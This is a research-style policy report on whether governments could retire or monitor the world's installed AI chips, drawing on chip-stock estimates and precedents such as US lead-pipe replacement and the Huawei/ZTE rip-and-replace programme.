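# Could governments retire the world's existing AI chips? Evidence from forced replacements of installed equipment

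## What would it mean to retire existing AI chips, and who proposes it?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software, is called inference. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which AI chips do far faster than ordinary processors.

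Developers train leading AI models on thousands of chips, linked by fast cables into a cluster that is usually inside a data centre. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

Many proposals for governing AI rely on regulating AI chips, because the chips are expensive and specialised and come from a handful of companies. Most of the rules apply when chips are made or exported, such as production caps, export licences and requirements for manufacturers to build in security features. These rules don't affect the installed base, which is all the chips that owners already have. A chip sold last year won't have a security feature introduced next year, and its owner doesn't need permission to keep running it. Aarne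 and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, favour putting a tamper-resistant security processor on AI chips, but concede that even requiring one on every new data-centre chip would leave large stocks of recent chips without it.

Retirement is any forced end to the unrestricted use of installed equipment, whether or not the equipment is destroyed. Few plans for AI explicitly include it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only one would gather existing chips into monitored facilities. That proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

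Some other plans come close to retiring existing chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, including a registry that would track each advanced chip from fabrication to data centre to destruction, though a registry alone wouldn't take any chips out of use. Aarne and Petrie want a census of existing chips, and hope owners would then send some back for modification.

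### Five forms of retirement

- *Replacement.* The owner gives up the old chip and gets one with a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature that reports or limits where or how the chip runs. The job is done only when somebody has accounted for the old chip. If the owner keeps it or sells it on, the swap has added to the world's computing capacity.
- *Retrofit.* The owner keeps the old chip and a technician attaches the mechanism to it, for instance a second processor inside an enclosure that wrecks the chip when it detects tampering. This counts as done once the owner can't remove or fool the device without leaving evidence. For devices that report a chip's location, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, locate the main weakness in the private key, the secret number with which the chip signs its reports. Anyone who extracts it can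 make the chip appear to be somewhere else.
- *Monitored relocation.* The chip moves to a site that inspectors can enter, or stays in one that has become such a site, and goes on working. Inspectors must match the chips to a register at the start. After that they have to keep confirming that no chip has left and that none is doing forbidden work, so this form is never finished in the way that a replacement is.
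- *Disabling.* The chip stops working but survives. Someone can plug an unplugged chip back in, so a power-off counts only for as long as an inspector keeps checking it. Damage to the chip's own circuits can make the disabling permanent.
- *Destruction.* Nobody can use the chip or its parts again. It counts as verified destruction when an inspector or other outside party confirms and records it. Without that record, officials can't tell a scrapped chip from a hidden one.

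The compliance rate is the share of covered equipment that owners surrender, remove or disable, so a government cannot calculate it without knowing how many chips there were to begin with. A holdout is an owner who keeps covered equipment after the deadline. Leakage is equipment that owners sell, export or hide instead of taking it out of use. Attrition is equipment that fails, wears out or gets replaced without any order, and officials can easily mistake it for compliance. In a buyback, the state pays owners to surrender equipment, voluntarily or under a ban. A rip-and-replace order requires owners to remove named suppliers' equipment and install a substitute, often with public money.

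### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safe, and they want a halt, possibly for decades, until that changes. Under their draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China, each with a veto, would lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval.

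To enforce those limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can enter. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in speed or memory and that sits in one place, shares fast connections or works on a common task. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would qualify. Smaller sets may stay where they are, as long as owners don't pool them or move them around to dodge the rule.

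The figure of 16 is based partly on how much computing that many chips can do. At 8-bit precision and half utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so an undeclared cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run only very slowly. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. A lower limit would catch more clusters, but Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce.

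An appendix to the draft sets out the order of work, starting with the largest clusters. The table shows the appendix's deadline for each cluster size and how long a cluster of that size would need for a run of 10^24 operations.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
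| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The deadlines closely match the training times only for the smallest clusters in each band. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run in about 31 hours, but inspectors would have until day 10 to reach it.

On day 1, inspectors would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. By day 10, the authorities would be working through sales records and interviewing the people who build and maintain data centres. By day 100, they would be moving clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to secured sites, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be monitored early, since relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of them.

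This schedule conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every covered cluster, down to the limit of 16, and to hand over a register of them. The appendix leaves clusters between 16 and 100 until year 2, so a state that kept exactly to the schedule could be in breach from day 121. The two can be partly reconciled, because owners must declare all covered clusters from the outset and the appendix has those declarations complete by day 100. The remaining time could then go to finding undeclared clusters. But Article V also requires states to locate and consolidate the clusters within the 120 days, and Scher and colleagues note that consolidation may have to wait for new data-centre space. They call their numbers best guesses. Two years looks like the more realistic estimate, and the 120-day deadline is probably better read as a way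 to put legal pressure on states. The commentary also raises the possibility of writing staged deadlines into the treaty, though later deadlines would give states more time to hide chips.

Most owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. The owner of a small cluster would send the chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows it to seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

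Destruction plays a smaller part. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage the components without permission. Governments might buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them secretly. The harshest provision requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either place its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the coalition's control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

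### Why the draft keeps the chips running

States could prevent large training runs either by removing the hardware or by monitoring how people use it. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring, mainly because monitored chips can keep running the AI services that people already use. Monitoring also gives states a reason to join, since members keep their chips and non-members can't buy any. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which allow countries without nuclear weapons to run nuclear facilities for peaceful purposes.

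Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, the interval between a decision to build superintelligence in defiance of the agreement and success in building it. A state that expelled the inspectors but still had its chips could start training very soon. If the chips and the factories that make them were gone, Scher and colleagues think that rebuilding might take a decade or more, and that other states would see it happening. They still don't consider the longer warning clearly worth the loss of all AI chips, because they believe that tracking and monitoring would work. Where inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, the draft agreement requires the operator to switch it off and inspectors to keep verifying that it stays off.

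This judgement depends on a premise from August 2025, that the models of the time could do little to advance AI research themselves. If that holds, inspectors can concentrate on training, which is much easier to recognise than dangerous inference. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve. Models have improved a great deal since, so by the draft's reasoning the case for switching off or destroying chips is now stronger.

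Scher and colleagues think that, until chips have better security features, consolidation is the only feasible option short of destroying the stockpiles. Leaving every chip in place and monitoring it remotely would be cheaper, but they argue that today's chips are not secure enough against an owner with physical access. An owner could also refuse to install new firmware, the low-level software that would do the reporting.

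### How long security features would take

Estimates of that wait come mostly from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that leading chip firms could develop adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months and at most four years. They proposed starting with firmware updates, then moving to chips that show evidence of tampering, and later to chips that nobody could tamper with. Scher and colleagues take from the same study a range of two to five years for good protection against a capable state that cheats in secret, with weaker options available in months, and then about four more years for new, secure chips to arrive in quantity.

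Newer work has not improved much on these figures. The *flex HEGs memo*, published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website in July 2024, forecast compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted effort. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and restarted the two-to-five-year estimate from that date. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and still relied on the 2024 estimate of 18 months to four years of development followed by four years of deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. *can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked for a better forecast but also ended up using the one from CNAS, suggesting it might be shortened a little.

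Retrofits might be quicker, since they don't have to wait for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one add-on device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that retrofitting would take one to two years. Both forecasts come from the same institute, and Ansari listed this type of device among those without working prototypes. Scher and colleagues also assumed that the authorities were already tracking the chips, so a government would still have to find them before retrofitting them.

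### Objections to retirement

Some of the objections come from people who favour controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan would prevent some useful AI from being built, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead in AI, and create a risk that inspectors leak secrets. Destroying all the chips would also end existing services, which monitoring would spare. Scher and colleagues treat even a 10% chance of human extinction as ample reason to act, but a reader who thinks the chance is far lower has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

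Retirement would also give governments a great deal of power over computing. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, admit that measures of this kind would significantly expand governmental authority over AI development. The draft agreement argues that an unchecked race would be worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who expect the race to end that way. The draft also cites precedents for placing inspectors inside private businesses, such as the two whom the American nuclear regulator stations at each commercial power plant. Power over chips would also give some states leverage over others. Ansari argues that many governments would find it unacceptable for someone else to be able to disable their chips remotely. A council that starts with two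 members, each with a veto, is open to much the same objection from all the states outside it.

Some researchers also doubt that the old chips matter enough. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, who all also worked on the draft agreement, described an alternative a few months earlier, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They reasoned that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, in which case governing existing chips "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use that lead to build defences, so it is probably enough to govern the most advanced systems as they advance.

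Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They add that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 a little over four years from now, so an unmonitored cluster would become more dangerous even if its hardware stayed the same. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to stop this trend. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the chips already installed are enough to build something dangerous. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues could reasonably hope that they weren't. But they also cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years, and such growth makes that hope harder to sustain as production continues.

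### Six features for comparing cases

No government has tried to retire AI chips worldwide. But governments have forced owners to give up telecom equipment, firearms, vehicles, television sets, refrigerants, chemical weapons and some computing hardware, and there are records of the costs, delays and evasion. How relevant each record is to AI chips depends mainly on six features.

- The number of owners. Inspectors can visit a few hundred companies, but millions of households have to come forward by themselves.
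- The value of the equipment to its owners. An owner who earns a lot from a machine, or whose security depends on it, will want more compensation and has more reason to hold out.
- Ease of detection. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 AI chips easy to find and one with fewer than 100 possibly quite difficult, so the answer for chips varies with the size of the cluster.
- The availability of a substitute. Owners give things up more readily when they can install a replacement and carry on. For AI chips the natural substitute is a chip with strong security features, which nobody yet sells.
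- Control over something the equipment needs, such as electricity, spare parts, a broadcast signal or software updates. A government that can cut off the supply may not have to collect the equipment at all.
- The number of governments that must agree. One state can clear its own territory, but a worldwide retirement can fail because of a single state that refuses and has enough chips.

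## How many AI chips are there, who owns them and can they be found?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. This outside estimate is the best available figure because no government publishes a count. Some of the chips were not yet running, because data centres need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

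The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the match is a coincidence because chips differ widely in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* counts Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the company's sales by late 2025, as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. It counts the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China, as 0.15, so one B300 has the capacity of about 17 H20s.

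It is easy to confuse H100-equivalents with physical chips. Koopmanschap and Barten give a worldwide total of 20.2 million "chips", but they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. They attribute 1.12 million of the total to China, and the quarterly figures for the Nvidia and Huawei models sold there add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but about 3 million physical chips.

The difference between computing capacity and chip count matters for a retirement because inspectors have to tag, move or destroy physical chips. China holds a little over 5% of the world's capacity but roughly 15% of the chips. Chips have also become faster, so fewer of them make a dangerous cluster. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows two eight-chip H100 servers, but a single server with eight B300s exceeds it, with a capacity of 20 H100-equivalents.

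### How the estimate works

Nvidia accounts for about half of all AI chips sold and about two-thirds of the capacity, so the total depends heavily on the estimate for Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue from computing hardware that Nvidia reports every quarter. Researchers divide that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say about the sales mix when they announce results. They then divide each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. For example, Nvidia reported about $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At an average of $37,000 each, that comes to roughly 300,000 chips.

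There is less evidence about other designers' chips. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and divides by an estimated cost per chip. For Amazon, Epoch AI starts from a company disclosure about one model, Trainium2, and adds evidence from large data centres. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates.

In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, but only 2% too low for the two together. The researchers suggest that they may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation.

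That is better than the stated uncertainty would suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals, and the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. These intervals are for particular chips in particular quarters, so some of the errors should cancel in a worldwide total. But the Nvidia check provides little evidence about the estimates for Amazon, where Epoch AI is least confident, or for Huawei, which matters most for an agreement with China.

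The count also has limits that the intervals don't reflect. It doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been scrapped, although this probably makes little difference while sales grow so fast. It leaves out gaming GPUs, which some AI developers use, and chips from most small designers. It also leaves out designers' unsold stock, which a government would need to include to know how many chips exist.

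### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI's estimate of the stock tripled during 2025. Growth then slowed slightly, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The capacity designers sell each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. An earlier estimate of seven months included 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT.

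Companies added about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold would have passed 30 million by mid-2026 and would be close to 50 million by the end of the year. The 2.6-fold annual growth gives nearly the same figure for mid-2026. These estimates could easily be off by several million, but any plan based on the figure of 20 million is already out of date.

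Rapid growth makes chips easier to count in one respect. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about three-fifths of it is less than a year old, so the sales records are recent and most of the first buyers still exist. But the longer schedule in the draft agreement allows inspectors two years to register every cluster. If they took that long and production continued at the present pace, they would finish with about six times as much capacity to supervise as when they started.

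### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The table combines these figures with Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown of the same data.

| Owner | Capacity at end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
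| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 | 46% |
| Other named companies, such as xAI | 1.4 | 7% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| Everyone else, including unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |

The US government could cover most of the world's AI chip capacity by sending orders to five companies, all headquartered in the US. Ownership was less concentrated in all of the retirements of household goods and firearms.

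The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so ordering Microsoft or Amazon to retire chips would also shut down some of the two labs' work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, and that some serve as collateral for loans. A government that disabled the chips in those data centres would probably have to deal with the lenders too.

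China's share is the least certain in the table. It excludes smuggled chips and, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains, the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise the share to nearly 9%. Customs records suggest a similar share, with about 10% of the capacity sold since 2022 ending up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72% in the United States.

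The final row of the table includes many smaller companies whose purchases Epoch AI hasn't separated out. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these chips, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That is only 5% of the total, but enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

### How many can be located

Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company, but had identified the sites of only about 3 million, or about 15% of the total. It found candidate sites in public sources, then confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images.

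The 15% is best read as a minimum, because a small research group reached it using public information and looked only for the largest sites. Google and the other large owners know where their chips are, and governments can require them to say. Governments could therefore in principle locate more than three-quarters of the world's capacity by asking the owners and checking their answers. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect most chips to enter a control system through declarations, leaving detection for undeclared chips.

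China would be harder. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The Chinese government could presumably produce a much better list, but other governments would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Why small clusters are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop anyone from misusing the chips at monitored sites, authorities must keep new chips from going anywhere else, and somebody must find the chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips fails first.

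They reason that the other two tasks deal with chips that are known to exist. Inspectors can watch each chip at a monitored site, or cut the power to the whole building if they have doubts, and both remain possible when the limit drops from 10,000 chips to 100. New chips come from a handful of factories, where authorities can track them one by one or stop production. In a search, inspectors don't start with known chips. As the limit falls, the sites get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check.

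| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Known data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

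Cooling equipment is the main visible clue to where AI chips are. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but gives off as much heat as a far bigger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. An installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

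Electricity use also makes large clusters easier to find than small ones. Looking for loads of 10 MW that hardly change between day and night narrows the search to a few thousand sites at most, but cryptocurrency mines have much the same load, and the US government has identified 137 such mines. A load of 0.1 MW is typical of a medium-sized business, of which there are millions. At about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 16 would draw about 16 kW, as much as two home car chargers.

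There is little evidence for a dividing line at 10 MW. Most of it comes from one test of a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show where detection stops working, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that owners are not trying to hide their data centres. If an owner disguises the cooling equipment or puts the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, they think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice.

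Some methods also need the country's cooperation. Satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its utilities. A state hiding a cluster could refuse both.

These sizes are a serious problem for the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days. A site of that size is already hard to tell apart from a hotel. The problem should get worse, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed and newer chips use less power for the same capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 draws about a fifth less power per H100-equivalent than an H100.

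Still, the search might only have to succeed once, because if authorities fully controlled new chips, the hidden stock couldn't grow and would gradually shrink as chips failed. Inspectors could also use sales records to ask each buyer to produce the chips it bought, rather than search for them. How well this worked would depend on how good the records were.

### Counting lead pipes

Millions of US homes get their water through a lead service line, the pipe connecting the building to the main under the street. Congress banned new lead pipes in 1986, but nobody kept a national list of the old ones. Many utilities had only paper records, some of them wrong, and often knew little about the part of the pipe on private land.

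The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required water utilities to compile inventories of their service lines by October 16, 2024 and make them public. Utilities serving more than 50,000 people had to put theirs online. Each line had to be listed as lead, galvanised steel that needed replacing, some other material, or unknown. Utilities could not identify the material of tens of millions of lines, between a fifth and a third of the national total.

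Estimates of the number of lead lines have changed substantially. In 2016, David Cornwell and colleagues used surveys of utilities to estimate that there were 6.1 million. The EPA estimated 9.2 million in 2023 from its own survey, then cut that to about 4 million in late 2025, once it had the inventories.

An error of that size would make a compliance rate meaningless. If there had been only 4 million lead lines and utilities had removed them all, they would have seemed only 43% finished when measured against the 2023 estimate, and officials would have kept looking for 5 million pipes that didn't exist. With AI chips, an estimate that was too low would do more harm than one that was too high, because a government might declare the work finished while many chips were still in use.

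Newark, New Jersey, shows that replacement can go quickly once the authorities have money and access. The city started replacing its lead lines in March 2019 and expected to need eight to ten years, but it replaced more than 23,000 in about three. Essex County borrowed $120 million in August 2019 so that property owners paid nothing. The city then passed an ordinance allowing crews to replace a line without the owner's permission, which saved a lot of time because most residents were tenants and landlords could be hard to reach. At the peak, crews replaced as many as 120 lines a day.

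The records of completed work were not entirely reliable either. In October 2024, federal prosecutors charged the chief executive and a foreman of one contractor with leaving lead pipes in the ground while telling the city they had replaced them. Newark had to go back and dig at addresses it had counted as finished. A retirement of AI chips would need outside inspectors for the same reason. Chip owners would also have a much stronger motive to cheat than people in Newark, few of whom wanted to keep a lead pipe when the city was offering a better one for free.

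### Why chips are easier to count and harder to keep track of

Records of AI chips are much better than records of lead pipes. Utilities and builders installed lead pipes over many decades, whereas designers sold most of today's AI computing capacity within the past two years. Nearly all of it came from a few companies that sell expensive products to corporate customers and report the revenue to investors. Epoch AI could estimate the total without inspecting any chips. A government with access to the designers' order books and the factories' production records should be able to make a far more accurate estimate, probably accurate enough to calculate a compliance rate for chips sold by Western companies.

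A sales record may not include the chip's final owner. Nvidia counts a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers and resells them. Each resale creates another set of records, often in another country and sometimes held by a seller who has reason not to disclose them.

AI chips are also harder to track than lead pipes because an owner can move a server in a van. A register of chip locations starts to go out of date as soon as inspectors leave, whereas each pipe a utility identifies permanently improves its inventory because the pipe stays in place. Announcing a retirement would give some owners a reason to sell or hide their chips before anyone counted them. This supports the draft agreement's plan to secure the major data centres first and do most of the counting later.

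## What did removing Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment cost, and how long did it take?

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese manufacturers of telecom equipment, such as the base stations that connect mobile phones to a network. Many operators bought from them because their prices were low. The United States and several European governments have ordered or negotiated the removal of this equipment because they feared that the Chinese state could use it to spy on traffic or shut networks down. These removals are one of the closer parallels to retiring AI chips in large data centres, because the equipment's owners are licensed companies whose customers rely on the service every day. The American removal is the best documented, because the law requires a progress report to Congress every 180 days.

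### The American programme

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act became law in March 2020. It required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment. In September 2020 carriers told the FCC that the work would cost about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, but by early 2022 carriers had applied for $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion.

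Some of the difference came from a larger pool of applicants, not cost overruns. The first figure came from carriers that received federal subsidies, for example to serve rural areas. When Congress provided the money, it also raised the size limit for applicants from 2 million customers to 10 million, and carriers outside the subsidy scheme could apply too. Congress set the budget before it knew who would apply, which explains at least part of the shortfall. The published totals don't separate the new applicants' costs from increases in the original carriers' estimates.

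The FCC gave priority to carriers with up to 2 million customers, but could initially cover only 39.5% of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress allowed it to borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, which it did in March 2025. With the loan, the FCC covered the priority carriers in full and paid Level 3, a company outside the priority group, about 30% of its estimate. The FCC (2026) repaid the loan that September, helped by a June spectrum auction that drew $3.57 billion in winning bids.

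### How carriers get paid

A carrier first applied with an estimate of its costs, using either prices from the FCC's published catalogue or its own figures with supporting documents. Once approved, it had a sum reserved for it, which it then had to claim invoice by invoice. The accounting firm Ernst & Young administers the fund and checks each claim against the catalogue's price ranges. It also compares the new equipment's functions with those of the equipment it replaces, which makes it harder for carriers to charge upgrades to the programme.

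Carriers had filed 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Reviewers took about 14 days to review each claim in the first quarter of that year, and officials judged fewer than 0.1% of payments improper. The paperwork was heavy, but slow reviews don't explain why the removal took years.

Each carrier has one year from its first payment to finish. It can get more time if it proves that the delay isn't its fault. Until it finishes, it must report on its progress every 90 days and on its spending twice a year. The FCC set out the remaining steps in *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). Within 10 days of its deadline, the carrier must certify that the old equipment is gone. It must submit its last claims within 120 days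 of the deadline, though it can ask for another 120. The administrator also visits every carrier to confirm that the old equipment has been destroyed. Carriers must keep their records for ten years in case of an audit.

A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation must repay everything it has received, and the FCC can exclude it from other subsidies. Fines for obstruction are much smaller. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty, less than half the price of one H100, against Stealth Communications, which it accused of refusing inspectors access to two sites. The threat of repayment is weaker for carriers that need the subsidy less, so a government would need a different penalty for AI companies that could afford to turn down a subsidy.

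### How far the work has got

Most carriers had to finish by May 8, 2026. By mid-June, more than six years after the law passed, carriers had certified completion for 53 of the 126 priority applications (42%). The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the $4.98 billion in approved estimates.

The 42% is a share of applications, so it could overstate the share of equipment removed if the smallest carriers finished first. The payments are weak evidence that this happened. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025) had counted 13 certified applications in December. Forty more followed in six months, but approved claims rose by only $158 million over roughly the same period. Late invoices could explain the small increase equally well.

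Certification is also the carrier's own statement, and the site visit usually comes afterwards. Only 12 applications (under 10%) had gone through the whole closing process by June, so destruction had been verified in few cases.

The final cost won't be known for a while. Carriers that kept to the May deadline may have until January 2027 to submit claims, and Level 3 has until May 2027 to do the physical work. In *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026), the FCC agreed to pay for administrative work done after the removal deadline but rejected a project management firm's request for more time to file claims.

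### Missing money and other delays

The lack of money caused the longest delay. Carriers had funding for only 39.5% of their approved costs from 2022 until May 8, 2025, when the FCC paid out the first of the borrowed money and restarted the one-year period for finishing the work. Several carriers that had already certified that they were finished reopened their projects when the rest of the money arrived, so the number of certified applications fell during 2025.

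After May 2025 the priority carriers were fully funded, so a shortage of public money can't explain why most applications were still incomplete a year later. In the latest progress reports, 35% of carriers described trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months before. Labour shortages affected 15%, up from 9%, and bad weather affected 15%, up from 4%. Another 11% were waiting for permits or for access to sites they leased.

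The increases don't necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Carriers stop reporting once they finish, so those still reporting are increasingly the ones with problems, and a carrier that wants an extension has a reason to describe its problems fully. But the common deadline may also have made the shortages worse. Carriers complained of growing competition for replacement equipment, as one would expect when dozens of companies with the same payment date turn to the same few suppliers.

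A week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months. Half of them blamed supply problems, seven blamed permitting and three blamed the weather (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). A few others couldn't get into customers' homes or had their payments frozen during an audit. One carrier had to relocate a migratory bird's nest. Another, in Alaska, sent its materials by barge and then by helicopter because there was no road.

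A lack of money delayed the programme by almost three years. Practical obstacles had added another six months to a year by mid-2026, even with full funding. The two causes can't be separated completely, because carriers also reported shortages of equipment and labour during the underfunded years. Still, with full funding in 2022, the work would probably have finished a couple of years earlier.

### Britain and Germany

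Britain gave its operators more time and no reimbursement. In July 2020 the government announced that they could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after that year and had to remove existing equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It expected its decisions that year to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. When it issued the legal orders in October 2022, it postponed one interim deadline, for removing Huawei from the core (the central systems that route traffic and manage customers), from January to December 2023, because some operators risked outages if they hurried. BT, the largest operator, reportedly missed the later date too, though little of its traffic still depended on Huawei's core by then. The 2027 deadline is still a year away, so it is not yet known whether operators will meet it.

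In January 2020, BT estimated that complying with the government's restrictions on Huawei would cost about £100 million a year for five years, or 2.4% of its annual investment. At that point the government had only capped Huawei's share of the network and excluded it from the core. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, cites the estimate as proof that removal is affordable, and notes that BT described the sum largely as planned investment brought forward. The comparison also applies to full removal, because BT said in July that it could absorb that within the same £500 million. It had seven years to do so, and could replace much of the equipment when it would have upgraded anyway.

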